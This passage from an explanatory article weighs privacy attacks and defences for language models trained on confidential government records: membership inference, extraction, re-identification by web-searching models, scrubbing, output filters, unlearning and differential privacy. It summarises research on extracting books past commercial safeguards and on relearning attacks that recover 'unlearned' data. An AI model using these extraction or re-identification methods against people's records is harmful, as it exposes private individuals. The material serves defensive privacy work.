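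*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how serious this was with attacks that didn't use a model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack found 43.2 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members. Checking whether all the dates in a text were before 2023 found 52.3 percent. A program based on which words each text contained found 94.7 percent.

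Their blind attacks beat the best published results on all eight test sets they examined, though only narrowly on some. In one set, the scientific papers used as members and non-members were a month apart, but papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI had just released, or a label linked to a conference deadline. Another set consisted of image captions. Software had translated the non-members into English, and stray Russian letters helped to tell the two groups apart.

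*SoK* (2024) found similar differences in all six datasets it examined. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that an updated version of WikiMIA probably has the same weakness.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared older Wikipedia articles that the developers had kept out of training with articles written after 2023. Neither group was in the training data, but the attacks still separated them, so the attacks must have been detecting the articles' age.

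The Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues also compares older training passages with newer controls, so it could have the same problem, though in a milder form because the dates are much closer together. A difference in topics could explain small differences in probability, but it can't easily explain why a model would reproduce 50 tokens exactly. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well the controls match the training passages.

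When researchers remove such differences, membership inference works much less well on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers train on huge collections and usually use each text only once, which may leave little trace of it. Text outside the training data also shares many phrases with text in it, so it is unclear what counts as a non-member.

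In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) avoided the flawed comparisons by training many models of their own, with up to 1 billion weights. The attacks succeeded, but under realistic conditions, given a random member and a random non-member, they would pick out the member less than 70 percent of the time. This result offers little reassurance to an agency that plans to fine-tune a model on a small set of files.

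### What an outsider can prove

Even a good membership attack may point to the wrong person. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag records that closely resemble a real member. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the file of a 62-year-old diabetic man, but not on the file of another man in the same town with almost the same age, test results and prescriptions. An attack may flag both. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these attacks can identify a memorized group of similar records but can't reliably show which of them the developer used.

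*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that people who want to show that an agency or company misused their data would need to know how often such an attack gives a false alarm. To find out, they would need versions of the model trained without their data, which they can't produce.

Zhang and colleagues say that canaries, the random secrets planted before training, can provide sound proof. If the planted code is picked at random from 1,000 possible codes, the other 999 are ideal controls. If the planted code ranks first, the matched-comparison formula gives *p* = 1/1,000. Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof, although the Wikipedia results show that a short extract isn't enough.

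An agency can tell a leak from a good guess more easily than an outsider can, because it controls the training data. It can leave out a random set of records, so that they differ from the rest only by chance. It has to do this before training, since experience with WikiMIA shows how hard it is to assemble a fair comparison afterwards.

### When a test finds nothing

A membership test and an extraction test can give different results for the same record. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) had a model generate 20 possible endings for each of 1,000 training passages, then used membership scores to pick the true one. Most of the scores did no better than choosing the ending with the highest probability under the model. They also cite Hayes and colleagues' finding that a record's vulnerability to membership inference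 doesn't directly track its risk of extraction. An agency therefore can't use a weak membership result as evidence that nobody could extract its records.

With 99 controls, *p* can't fall below 0.01. If a hospital insisted on a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test could not detect a leak even if the model recited every letter word for word. The hospital would need at least 999 controls.

A matched comparison limits false alarms but does not measure how much memorization it misses. In the book experiment, only one passage of *Killer Instinct* cleared its threshold. Cooper and colleagues therefore report effectively no evidence that the model had memorized the book, but a different prompt or scoring method might still reveal some memorization.

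## Removing secrets from training data and blocking them in outputs

An agency that can't be sure what its model will memorize can still delete identifying details and repeated passages before training, screen the model's answers, or try to erase particular records from the trained weights. These methods resemble suppression and coarsening in published tables, because the agency decides which details are dangerous and then withholds or blurs them, without adding random noise.

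Suppose an army wants to fine-tune a model on its personnel files, which include this invented report:

> On 14 March, Captain Dana Whitlock, the only veterinarian at Fort Harlan, entered treatment for alcohol dependence, three weeks after the death of her husband, a county judge. Case 77-4192.

An email in the files quotes the report in full. Whitlock's annual review says the base's vet was away in the spring with a drinking problem.

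### Scrubbing names and identifiers

Scrubbing software finds identifying details and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. The simplest detectors are rules, such as a pattern that matches anything formatted like a Social Security number. Others are models trained on documents in which people have marked names, places and dates. The newest approach uses a general-purpose language model to find the identifiers.

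*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) compared these approaches on the medical notes of children with cancer. Pattern matching alone found 57 percent of the identifiers, and three conventional tools found between 76 and 80 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, a language model, found 98.3 percent, but it also flagged 2,264 harmless pieces of text. At that detection rate, scrubbing an archive with a million identifiers would leave 17,000 in place. The real number could be higher, since the answer keys used to score such tools also miss some identifiers.

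False alarms can also cause harm. One conventional tool treated drugs, diagnoses and body parts as identifiers, and *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that wrong deletions can change the medical facts in a note.

Agencies can't always use the strongest language models for scrubbing, because data agreements often forbid sending records to an outside service, as *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) points out. Models that run on an agency's own machines can do well too. *Morpheus* (2026) cites a test on 250 German clinical letters in which a locally run model removed 99.2 percent of the identifying characters. But the test covered only the patient's name, birth date, number and address, not details such as dates of care and doctors' names.

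Scrubbing training data can greatly reduce leakage, as an early experiment shows. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on European human rights cases. They gave an attacker sentences with a name removed and 100 candidates for each missing name. The attacker chose correctly 70 percent of the time when the model was trained on the original text, but 1 percent of the time when it was trained on scrubbed text.

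This result probably overstates how well scrubbing works, because the researchers also relied on automatic detectors to decide what counted as an identifier. A name the detectors missed could stay in the training data without counting as a leak. The scrubbed model had also memorized much of the remaining text. Given one sentence from the training data and one from outside it, a membership attack ranked the training sentence higher 82 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent without scrubbing.

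If the software works perfectly, the report on Captain Whitlock now reads:

> On [DATE], [NAME], the only veterinarian at [PLACE], entered treatment for alcohol dependence, three weeks after the death of her husband, a county judge. Case [NUMBER].

The annual review contains no name or number, so the software leaves it unchanged. But anyone who works at the base and recognizes the events still knows who it describes, and a stranger might find her through the judge's obituary.

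### How context gives the name back

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 12 scrubbing tools. The researchers took combinations of real characteristics from the Census Bureau's public microdata, added invented names and numbers, and had a language model write medical conversations, meeting transcripts and chatbot sessions around them. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation and date of birth. After scrubbing, the same model tried to recover these identifiers. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or enough indirect ones to narrow the search to fewer than five people in the United States.

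| How the text expressed the details | No scrubbing | Average of 12 tools | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly, in standard form | 100% | 44% | 22% |
| Plainly, in unusual form | 98% | 69% | 33% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% | 19% |

The researchers deliberately chose people whose characteristics made them easy to single out, so the rates for ordinary people would be lower. Microsoft's tool, the best in the first two rows, did well partly by deleting a lot of harmless text. When the details were only implied, the average tool barely helped.

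Attackers with web search are a further problem. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves online. The five strongest attackers, all language models with web search, each identified just under half of the people. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews whose subjects the attackers had identified. In 85.3 percent of these, at least one attacker still identified the subject.

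That figure combines several attackers and covers people with an unusually large public presence. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released without names and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent. In both studies the attacker also had the whole scrubbed text, which someone querying a trained model would first have to extract.

### The parallel with complementary suppression

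In the steel table, withholding North's sales did not protect the figure until the agency also withheld three other numbers, because readers could calculate it from the rest of the table. Removing a name from training data fails for the same reason, since details such as "the only veterinarian" and "a county judge" reveal the name almost as surely as the row totals revealed North's sales.

The statisticians' remedy is harder to apply to training data. A table comes with a complete list of equations, so the agency can calculate which other cells to withhold and how much uncertainty remains. For the report on Captain Whitlock, facts outside the files, such as those in a staff directory or an obituary, serve the same purpose as the equations, and new facts can appear after the model's release.

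The nearest equivalent is software that tries to re-identify the person in text it has scrubbed, deletes whatever details identified them, and tries again. In tests by Krčo and colleagues, this cut re-identification to 2 percent for plainly stated details when the software had a list of the exact kinds of detail that mattered. With a general list from a standard scrubbing tool, the rate was 56 percent, worse than with most of the simpler tools. An agency with a narrow set of forms could probably write a good list, but writing one for decades of free-text reports would be much harder.

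Coarsening also works on text. The army could rewrite the report as "An officer entered treatment for alcohol dependence in the spring", which could describe many people. But the model could no longer learn from this case that officers may need help after a bereavement, and such lessons may be why the army wanted to train on the reports.

### Removing repeated passages

Repetition makes memorization more likely, so developers often remove duplicates before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) developed two ways to find them. To find exact copies, a program joins all the documents into one long text and sorts every starting point in it alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts identical passages next to each other, so a single pass through the sorted list finds them. The researchers removed repeats of at least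 50 tokens.

To find documents that are nearly the same, the program breaks each one into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares the two sets:

similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either document

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program estimates similarity from short numerical fingerprints and closely examines only the likely matches.

Lee and colleagues trained models on a large collection of web pages, with and without duplicates. When run without a prompt, the model trained on the original pages copied 1.9 percent of its output from the training data in passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing duplicates by either method reduced this to less than 0.2 percent. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that removing duplicates led to a twentyfold drop in the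 number of distinct training passages that models reproduced.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Government agencies may gain less than this from removing duplicates, because Lukas and colleagues found that leakage of personal details from their fine-tuned models rose only in proportion to the number of copies. At that rate, removing nine of ten copies would reduce leakage about tenfold.

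Deduplication is still worth doing. It runs on ordinary processors, and it shrank the datasets Lee and colleagues studied by up to 19 percent without making the models less accurate. But the researchers warn that it isn't enough to protect passwords or medical records, which they say should never be in the training data.

Removing exact duplicates from training data can leave near-copies, which also add to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted artificial passages in training data along with altered versions of them. A version with a tenth of its tokens replaced added at least 60 percent as much memorization as an exact copy, and a version with half replaced added 13 to 19 percent as much. For passages that appeared about 1,000 times in a widely used public dataset, the researchers estimated that removing exact 50-token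 repeats would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each, counting only versions within 20 edits of the original.

Deleting only whole documents works even less well. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) attributes the small benefit of deduplication in one family of models to matching only whole documents. If a benefits office's yearly letters were identical except for the date and amount, deleting one would leave near-copies of it in the training data.

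A passage that truly appears only once still carries a small risk. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reports that most text that models seemed to memorize after few repetitions had near-copies or followed a template. But Lukas and colleagues saw models leak personal details that appeared only once in the training data, and some of the models trained by Wei and colleagues answered test questions better after a single exposure. Training settings matter too. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a way to make a model memorize more strongly, and the method also affected text that appeared exactly once. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled copying at every level of repetition. An agency that removes duplicates but then trains on its files several times therefore loses part of the benefit of removing them.

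In the army's files, the email and the report are now identical where they overlap. But the scrubbed report has only 26 words, probably fewer than the usual minimum of 50 tokens, so the program would miss the overlap. If the army lowers the minimum to 20 tokens, the program deletes the copy in the email. The annual review stays because it shares almost no wording with the report, so the model still has two sources for the captain's drinking problem.

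### Blocking answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks anything that matches a protected text or pattern. It suits details with a fixed format, such as case numbers, and the agency can update it without retraining the model. It has to respond the same way to real and invented numbers, or a blocked answer would confirm that a number is real. A filter doesn't protect against someone who has the model's weights, because they can run the model without it.

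A filter that blocks only exact copies of training data can still let memorized text through. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that stopped every exact copy. The model still produced memorized text in altered form when the prompt was changed slightly, and sometimes when it was not changed at all.

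Safeguards on commercial services have also failed to block exact text. Ahmed and colleagues extracted a near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* from Claude, and Reisner reports in *AI's Memorization Crisis* that *The Great Gatsby*, *1984* and *Frankenstein* were also extracted nearly in full.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or simply instruct it to protect people's privacy. Wen and Li tested a one-paragraph privacy instruction, which cut correct identifications from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. Such an instruction would stop many casual users. But 58 percent of the answers that withheld the name still described what was distinctive about the person. Although these answers followed the instruction, they gave readers most of what they needed to find the name.

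Suppose the army blocks any answer that repeats 20 or more tokens in a row from the scrubbed report. A colleague asks why the vet was away in the spring, and the model replies that she was being treated for alcoholism after her husband, a judge, died. The filter allows this answer because it doesn't repeat 20 tokens in a row from the report. A filter that blocked all discussion of soldiers' health would catch it, but then the army couldn't ask the model how often bereaved officers need treatment.

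### Unlearning

Sometimes an agency finds out only after training that a file should not have been in the data. Unlearning methods try to remove the file's influence by adjusting the trained model's weights. One approach runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model is less likely to produce it, while continuing normal training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. Another disrupts the model's internal calculations whenever the unwanted subject comes up. A third trains the model to reply that it doesn't know when asked about it.

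Wei and colleagues could test unlearning unusually well because they had also trained models without the inserted biographies. They used three methods to try to erase half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times while keeping the other half. Ideally, the resulting model would match the models trained without the biographies on the erased half and be unchanged on the rest. No method achieved this, and all three also damaged the model's memory of biographies it was supposed to keep.

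A bigger problem is that erased knowledge often comes back after a little more training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous knowledge that a well-known method had supposedly removed. It cites the conclusion that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides knowledge. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps restored nearly all of a model's erased ability on a biology test, and none of the methods tested, including the paper's own, withstood fine-tuning.

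The most informative test is to retrain the model on some of the erased facts and ask it about the others. Suppose a hospital erases the diagnoses of 100 patients from a model, and an attacker retrains the model on 50 of them. If the model then also reveals the other 50 diagnoses, they must still have been in the weights, because the retraining data contained no information about those patients. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that such tests had recovered more than 88 percent of the supposedly erased knowledge.

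Newer methods have had mixed results. *BLADE* (2026) reduced leakage almost to zero on a set of invented biographies, but it performed worse after the researchers retrained the model on the erased material. In a similar test, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) held up better than older methods, though not as well as a model retrained without the data. Both tests are hard to interpret because any model can learn facts it is taught again. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* has the best evidence of lasting removal. It also alters minor features of the model's internal signals that other methods leave alone, and those changes largely survived retraining. An agency would still need to see it work on repeated personal records before relying on it.

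Unlearning is more useful to an agency that never releases the model's weights, because outsiders then can't retrain the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that the owner could also reapply the unlearning after each update with little computation.

Retraining without the file is more reliable. An agency that fine-tuned a public model can go back to the public version and repeat only the fine-tuning. It needs to have kept the original model, the training files, and an index for finding every document about a given person.

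The index matters because removing one document may not remove the fact. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers deleted every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete a significant share of them. Much of the memorized text they found was standard wording, such as software licenses. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives other examples of predictable text, including a list of American presidents with their dates. Captain Whitlock's treatment is not predictable, but if the army deletes the report and retrains, the model can still learn about it from the annual review.

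Retraining also does not remove copies of the old model that outsiders already have, and comparing these with the new version may help them work out what the agency removed.

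## Differential privacy for tables and for training

Scrubbing fails when the software overlooks an identifying detail such as "the only veterinarian". Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much any single record can affect a release, whatever the record contains, so no one has to recognize such details. The Census Bureau used it to protect the 2020 Census, and developers can use it when training models.

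### The definition

Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two versions of a dataset that differ in one record, and *M* is a program that computes a release from the data with some randomness. The program is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible releases,

P[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ

Here *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. A small epsilon forces the two probabilities to be nearly equal, so the release reveals little about which version of the record the agency used.

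For example, an agency may want to publish how many people on a street receive disability benefits. The true count is 2 if Ann receives them and 1 if she doesn't. The agency adds a random whole number to the count. This number has a 46 percent chance of being 0 and a 17 percent chance each of being +1 or −1, and each number further from 0 is *e* times less likely than the one before it. The chance that the agency publishes a 2 is therefore 46 percent if Ann receives benefits and 17 percent if she doesn't. The first chance is *e* times the second, and no published number can give a larger ratio, so epsilon is 1.

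The other term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains why it has to be tiny. A program that picks one of *N* people at random and publishes that person's whole record satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/*N*, although it always exposes someone. Delta should therefore be well below 1/*N*. The 2020 Census counted about 331 million people, so 1/*N* is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the Bureau states its guarantee for a delta of 10⁻¹⁰.

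The definition expresses the leave-one-out standard as a formula. A differentially private study could still lead the insurer to raise Charlie's premium, but Charlie's own record would have contributed very little to what the insurer learned.

### Epsilon as a bet

Imagine an attacker who is betting on whether the agency used a certain person's record, and who starts with no idea either way. If delta is negligible, the release can raise the attacker's certainty from 50 percent to at most

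*e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε)

Other starting points follow the same rule, because the release can multiply the attacker's odds by at most *e*^ε.

| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.73% |
| 17 | 99.999996% | 99.996% |

An epsilon of 1 or 2 guarantees meaningful protection. At an epsilon of 17, the formula allows an attacker to become almost certain of something that seemed very unlikely at first. These are upper limits that hold even for an attacker who knows every other record in the data. Most attackers know much less and would learn less.

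### Adding up the losses

If an agency makes two releases from the same records, each with independent noise, the two ratios multiply. Since *e*^ε₁ × *e*^ε₂ = *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂), the epsilons add, a property called composition. Three tables with an epsilon of 1 each have a total epsilon of 3, which raises the limit in the bet from 73 to 95 percent. If an agency published the count for Ann's street 100 times, with fresh noise and an epsilon of 1 each time, the total epsilon would be 100, and readers could average the noise away.

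The budget therefore has to cover everything the agency will ever publish from the data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), which set the parameters for an early test release, warned that many other publications would draw on the same budget.

Suppression and swapping give an agency no way to calculate how much protection remains after another release. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues point out that suppression protects a figure only from someone who has no relevant information beyond what the agency published. In the earlier table of three counties, the published totals showed only that North's steel sales were between 25 and 205. If a trade magazine then printed North's timber sales, a reader could find the exact steel figure with one subtraction and the other hidden numbers with two more. Differential privacy also weakens with every release, but the agency can calculate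 in advance by how much.

Differential privacy is also immune to post-processing, a property that matters even more for models. Once the noise is in place, no further calculation can increase the privacy loss unless it goes back to the confidential data. If an agency trains a model with differential privacy, the same limit applies even if a user examines the weights or asks any number of questions, including ones no reviewer has thought to test.

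### Noise in published counts

The Bureau's system for 2020, the TopDown algorithm, works in two phases. For the redistricting file, the first detailed release, it began by taking noisy measurements of the nation and of every state, county, tract, block group and block. It counted each area's residents in several ways, such as in total, by race, and by whether they were old enough to vote. The most detailed count had 2,016 cells, one for each combination of race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence. The algorithm added a separate random whole number, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, to every count.

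The noisy counts are inconsistent with each other. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census*, a 2021 handbook from the U.S. Census Bureau, shows this with five imaginary blocks. Each entry below gives the number of children, adults and all residents.

| Block | True counts | With noise | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 75, 100 | 25, 71, 102 | 27, 71, 98 |
| 2 | 20, 70, 90 | 17, 72, 93 | 19, 72, 91 |
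| 3 | 10, 40, 50 | 12, 37, 48 | 12, 37, 49 |
| 4 | 1, 9, 10 | −1, 10, 11 | 0, 11, 11 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |

After noise is added, block 4 has minus one child, and block 5 has four adults among three residents. The five noisy totals add up to 257, but the protected total for the whole block group is 254.

The second phase repairs these contradictions from the top down. The program finds the national table without negative numbers that is closest to the noisy national measurements, giving more weight to measurements with less noise. It rounds the result to whole numbers and keeps it fixed. It then does the same for the states, whose tables must add up to the national one, then for the counties in each state, and so on down to the blocks. Finally, it turns the block counts into a file with one artificial record per person, and the Bureau makes its tables from that file.

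Some figures, called invariants, stay exact: each state's total population, the number of housing units on each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters on each block, such as prisons and dormitories. The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Bureau treats the other two as public because it relies on local governments and demographers to help keep its address list up to date. It adds noise to the number of people living in those buildings, but the count for an occupied dormitory must be at least one.

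Publishing a figure exactly means an infinite epsilon, and the official privacy budget leaves out these exact figures, called invariants. The smallest state has more than half a million residents, so its total reveals almost nothing about any one of them to an ordinary attacker. But nobody can state the guarantee for the whole release as simply as the definition suggests, and *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of how the system affects redistricting, calls the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

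The Bureau tuned the system on 2010 data, because settings chosen to suit the 2020 records could have leaked something about those records. But staff did compare the final output with the confidential 2020 file to look for serious errors. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues acknowledge that this check did not strictly follow the rules of differential privacy, although staff found nothing to correct.

### The 2020 budget

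The Bureau kept its accounts in ρ (rho), the measure used in a variant of differential privacy that suits bell-shaped noise. Rhos add up just as epsilons do. The handbook gives a rho of 2.56 for the data on people and 0.07 for the data on housing units, or 2.63 in total. For any chosen delta, a standard formula converts rho to epsilon:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is 23.03, so the data on people have an epsilon of 2.56 + 2√(2.56 × 23.03), or about 17.9. The Bureau reports 17.14 because it used a slightly tighter conversion.

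There are two other figures for the same release. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) announced an epsilon of 19.61 (17.14 for people plus 2.47 for housing). Adding the two rhos first and then converting the total, as in the handbook, gives 17.44. Both are valid upper limits on the same privacy loss, and the lower one is more precise.

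The order of these steps matters much more when there are many measurements. If an agency takes 100 measurements with a rho of 0.01 each, the total rho is 1, which converts to an epsilon of 10.6. If the agency instead converted each rho to an epsilon before adding, it would get about 0.97 for each measurement and 97 in total, although the noise would be the same.

Rho also determines the amount of noise. For each set of counts in TopDown, the variance of the noise is 1/ρ, where ρ is that set's share of the budget. The Bureau gave about 11 percent of the budget for people to the county level, and most of that to the counties' total populations, for which ρ was about 0.21. The variance is therefore about 4.7, and the typical error is about two people, whether the county has 500 residents or 5 million. Blocks received only 4 percent, nearly all of it for the 2,016-cell table. The typical noise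 in each cell is therefore about three people, which is enough to hide a single resident.

The official figures somewhat overstate the privacy loss. Su, Su and Wang (2026), in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, calculated the exact loss for a more detailed census file that the Bureau released later with a rho of 4.9622. They found that the Bureau could have given the same guarantee with 15 to 25 percent less noise variance.

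### Noise in training

Developers usually train models with differential privacy by using DP-SGD, a modified version of the ordinary training step that Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. The gradient for a training example is a list with one number per weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the error on the example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, so a single unusual example with a very large gradient can have a large effect on the model.

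DP-SGD limits this effect by clipping, which shrinks any gradient that is longer than a chosen maximum. Suppose a model has only two weights, a batch has three patients, and the maximum length is 1:

| Patient | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| C | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| Sum | (2.7, 3.6) | 4.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |

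Without clipping, patient A's unusual file would have dominated the step. Clipping divides A's gradient by 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The program then adds a random number, with a standard deviation of, say, 1, to each part of the sum. If it draws 0.9 and −0.7, the sum becomes (1.2, −0.3). The program divides this by the batch size of 3 to get (0.4, −0.1) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

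Leaving out any one patient would change the clipped sum by at most 1, which is no more than the typical noise in each part, so the step gives little evidence of whether A's file was in the batch. In this tiny batch, the noise also hides whatever the patients have in common. But the amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so the model can still learn common patterns from a batch of half a million.

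The last part of the method is a program called a privacy accountant, which adds up how much of the privacy budget each step uses. Picking each batch at random reduces the amount each step uses, because any given record is absent from most steps and an attacker doesn't know which steps included it.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained a model with 1 billion weights with differential privacy from the start. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training data had 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so the chance that any one sequence appeared in a given step was about 1 in 25,000. The finished model has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

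The guarantee covers only data that the developer trained on with DP-SGD, which is why VaultGemma still leaked details from later fine-tuning without DP-SGD. Fine-tuning a public model with DP-SGD does not protect people whose details the model had already memorized.

### Synthetic records and text

An agency can release artificial records instead of protected tables or a protected model. TopDown already creates a file of artificial people and builds its tables from it. For text, an agency could fine-tune a language model on its confidential letters with DP-SGD and use the model to generate new ones. The model's privacy guarantee also covers the new letters, because generating them is post-processing. The agency could generate any number of letters without using more of the privacy budget, and could give them to a contractor to train any other model by ordinary methods.

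Another approach needs no training. The agency gives a public model several batches of real letters, combines the model's predictions for the next word, adds noise, picks a word, and repeats. Each new word draws on the real letters again, so the privacy budget limits how much text the agency can produce.

Synthetic records can expose real ones, because a model trained without noise can memorize a real letter and copy it into the synthetic collection. Even if the model was trained with differential privacy, staff may later delete synthetic letters that look too much like real ones. The privacy guarantee then no longer covers the remaining collection, because the choice of what to delete depends on the confidential letters.

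### What counts as one record

An epsilon is hard to interpret unless the unit it protects is stated. In the census, the unit is one person's record, and each person is supposed to have exactly one. Facts that a household shares get weaker protection because they appear in more than one record. If all five members of a family have the same ethnicity, that fact appears in five records.

When epsilon is the limit for one record, the limit for *k* records together is *k* times epsilon. Changing one record can multiply the probability of a release by up to *e*^ε, so changing *k* records can multiply it by up to *e*^(*k*ε). With an epsilon of 1 per person, the limit for the ethnicity shared by a family of five is 5, and an attacker who was 50 percent certain of it could become 99.3 percent certain.

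VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or fewer than 800 words, so a long document fills several units. Some documents could also enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. For a sequence that appears seven times, epsilon can be as high as 14, and delta can rise from about 1 in 9 billion to as much as 1 in 48,000.

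Suppose an agency trains a model with the same guarantee, and a secret appears in 50 reports that each fill one sequence. The epsilon for the secret is 100, and the formula for delta gives a value above 1, the maximum for any probability, so the guarantee places no limit on what the model reveals about the secret. The noise may still keep the model from learning the secret, but the agency would have to test that.

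The solution is to make the person the unit of privacy. The program can combine the gradients of all the documents about someone and clip the combined gradient, so that 50 reports have no more influence than one. Or the agency can cap the number of documents per person and divide the privacy budget among them. With a cap of 50, an epsilon of 0.04 per document gives 2 per person, ignoring delta.

Either way, the agency needs to know which documents concern whom. A program that groups the army's files by name would put the report on Captain Whitlock with the email quoting it, but would treat the annual review, which doesn't name her, as someone else's. Her documents would then be split between two groups, which would double her epsilon. Missing a document is much less serious here than in scrubbing, where one overlooked document could reveal the secret. Grouping is harder when the secret concerns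 an operation or a weapon, because the reports may not share a name.

### Whether a large epsilon protects anyone

An epsilon of 17.14 lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of nearly 28 million. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says the protection people actually get at such high values "is harder to know".

In their reconstruction study, Abowd and colleagues also tried their attack on 2010 data protected with the new system. They used the settings of the later, more detailed file, whose rho of 4.9622 converts to an epsilon of about 26 by the formula above. They found that the system defended against the attack even with these settings, although they accept that undiscovered attacks might succeed.

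A weak formal limit can stop a real attack partly because the limit covers everything the tables could reveal about a person, while most attackers want one fact. The handbook breaks the redistricting budget down and gives an epsilon of 10.08 for race alone and 3.06 for the block someone lives on when the attacker already knows the block group. The reconstruction attack also depended on exact figures. Once the tables contain noise, the true records usually don't fit them, so an attacker can no longer prove that a reconstruction is right. For example, a block shown with one resident may actually have four or none.

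Epsilon can also make a moderate change in noise look enormous. Between April and June 2021, the Bureau raised its announced total epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61, which multiplied the limit on an attacker's odds by about 1,650. Rho rose from 1.095 to 2.63 over the same period, which would have reduced the typical noise by only about 35 percent if every count had kept the same share of the budget.

Even supporters of the system don't claim that the formal limit is strong. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not because they gave "rock-solid provable guarantees". The main evidence that the 2020 data are safe is therefore that a known attack fails, which is weaker than a proof. Swapping also seemed safe until the Bureau attacked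 it seriously. The new system's remaining advantages are that outsiders can study its code and settings, and that the Bureau can calculate how much each further release adds to the privacy loss.

### Auditing a guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the program correctly implements the algorithm analyzed in the proof. If a programmer clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, the model trains normally but lacks the promised protection. Auditors can catch such mistakes by attacking the trained model.

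The definition limits how well any membership attack can work:

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ

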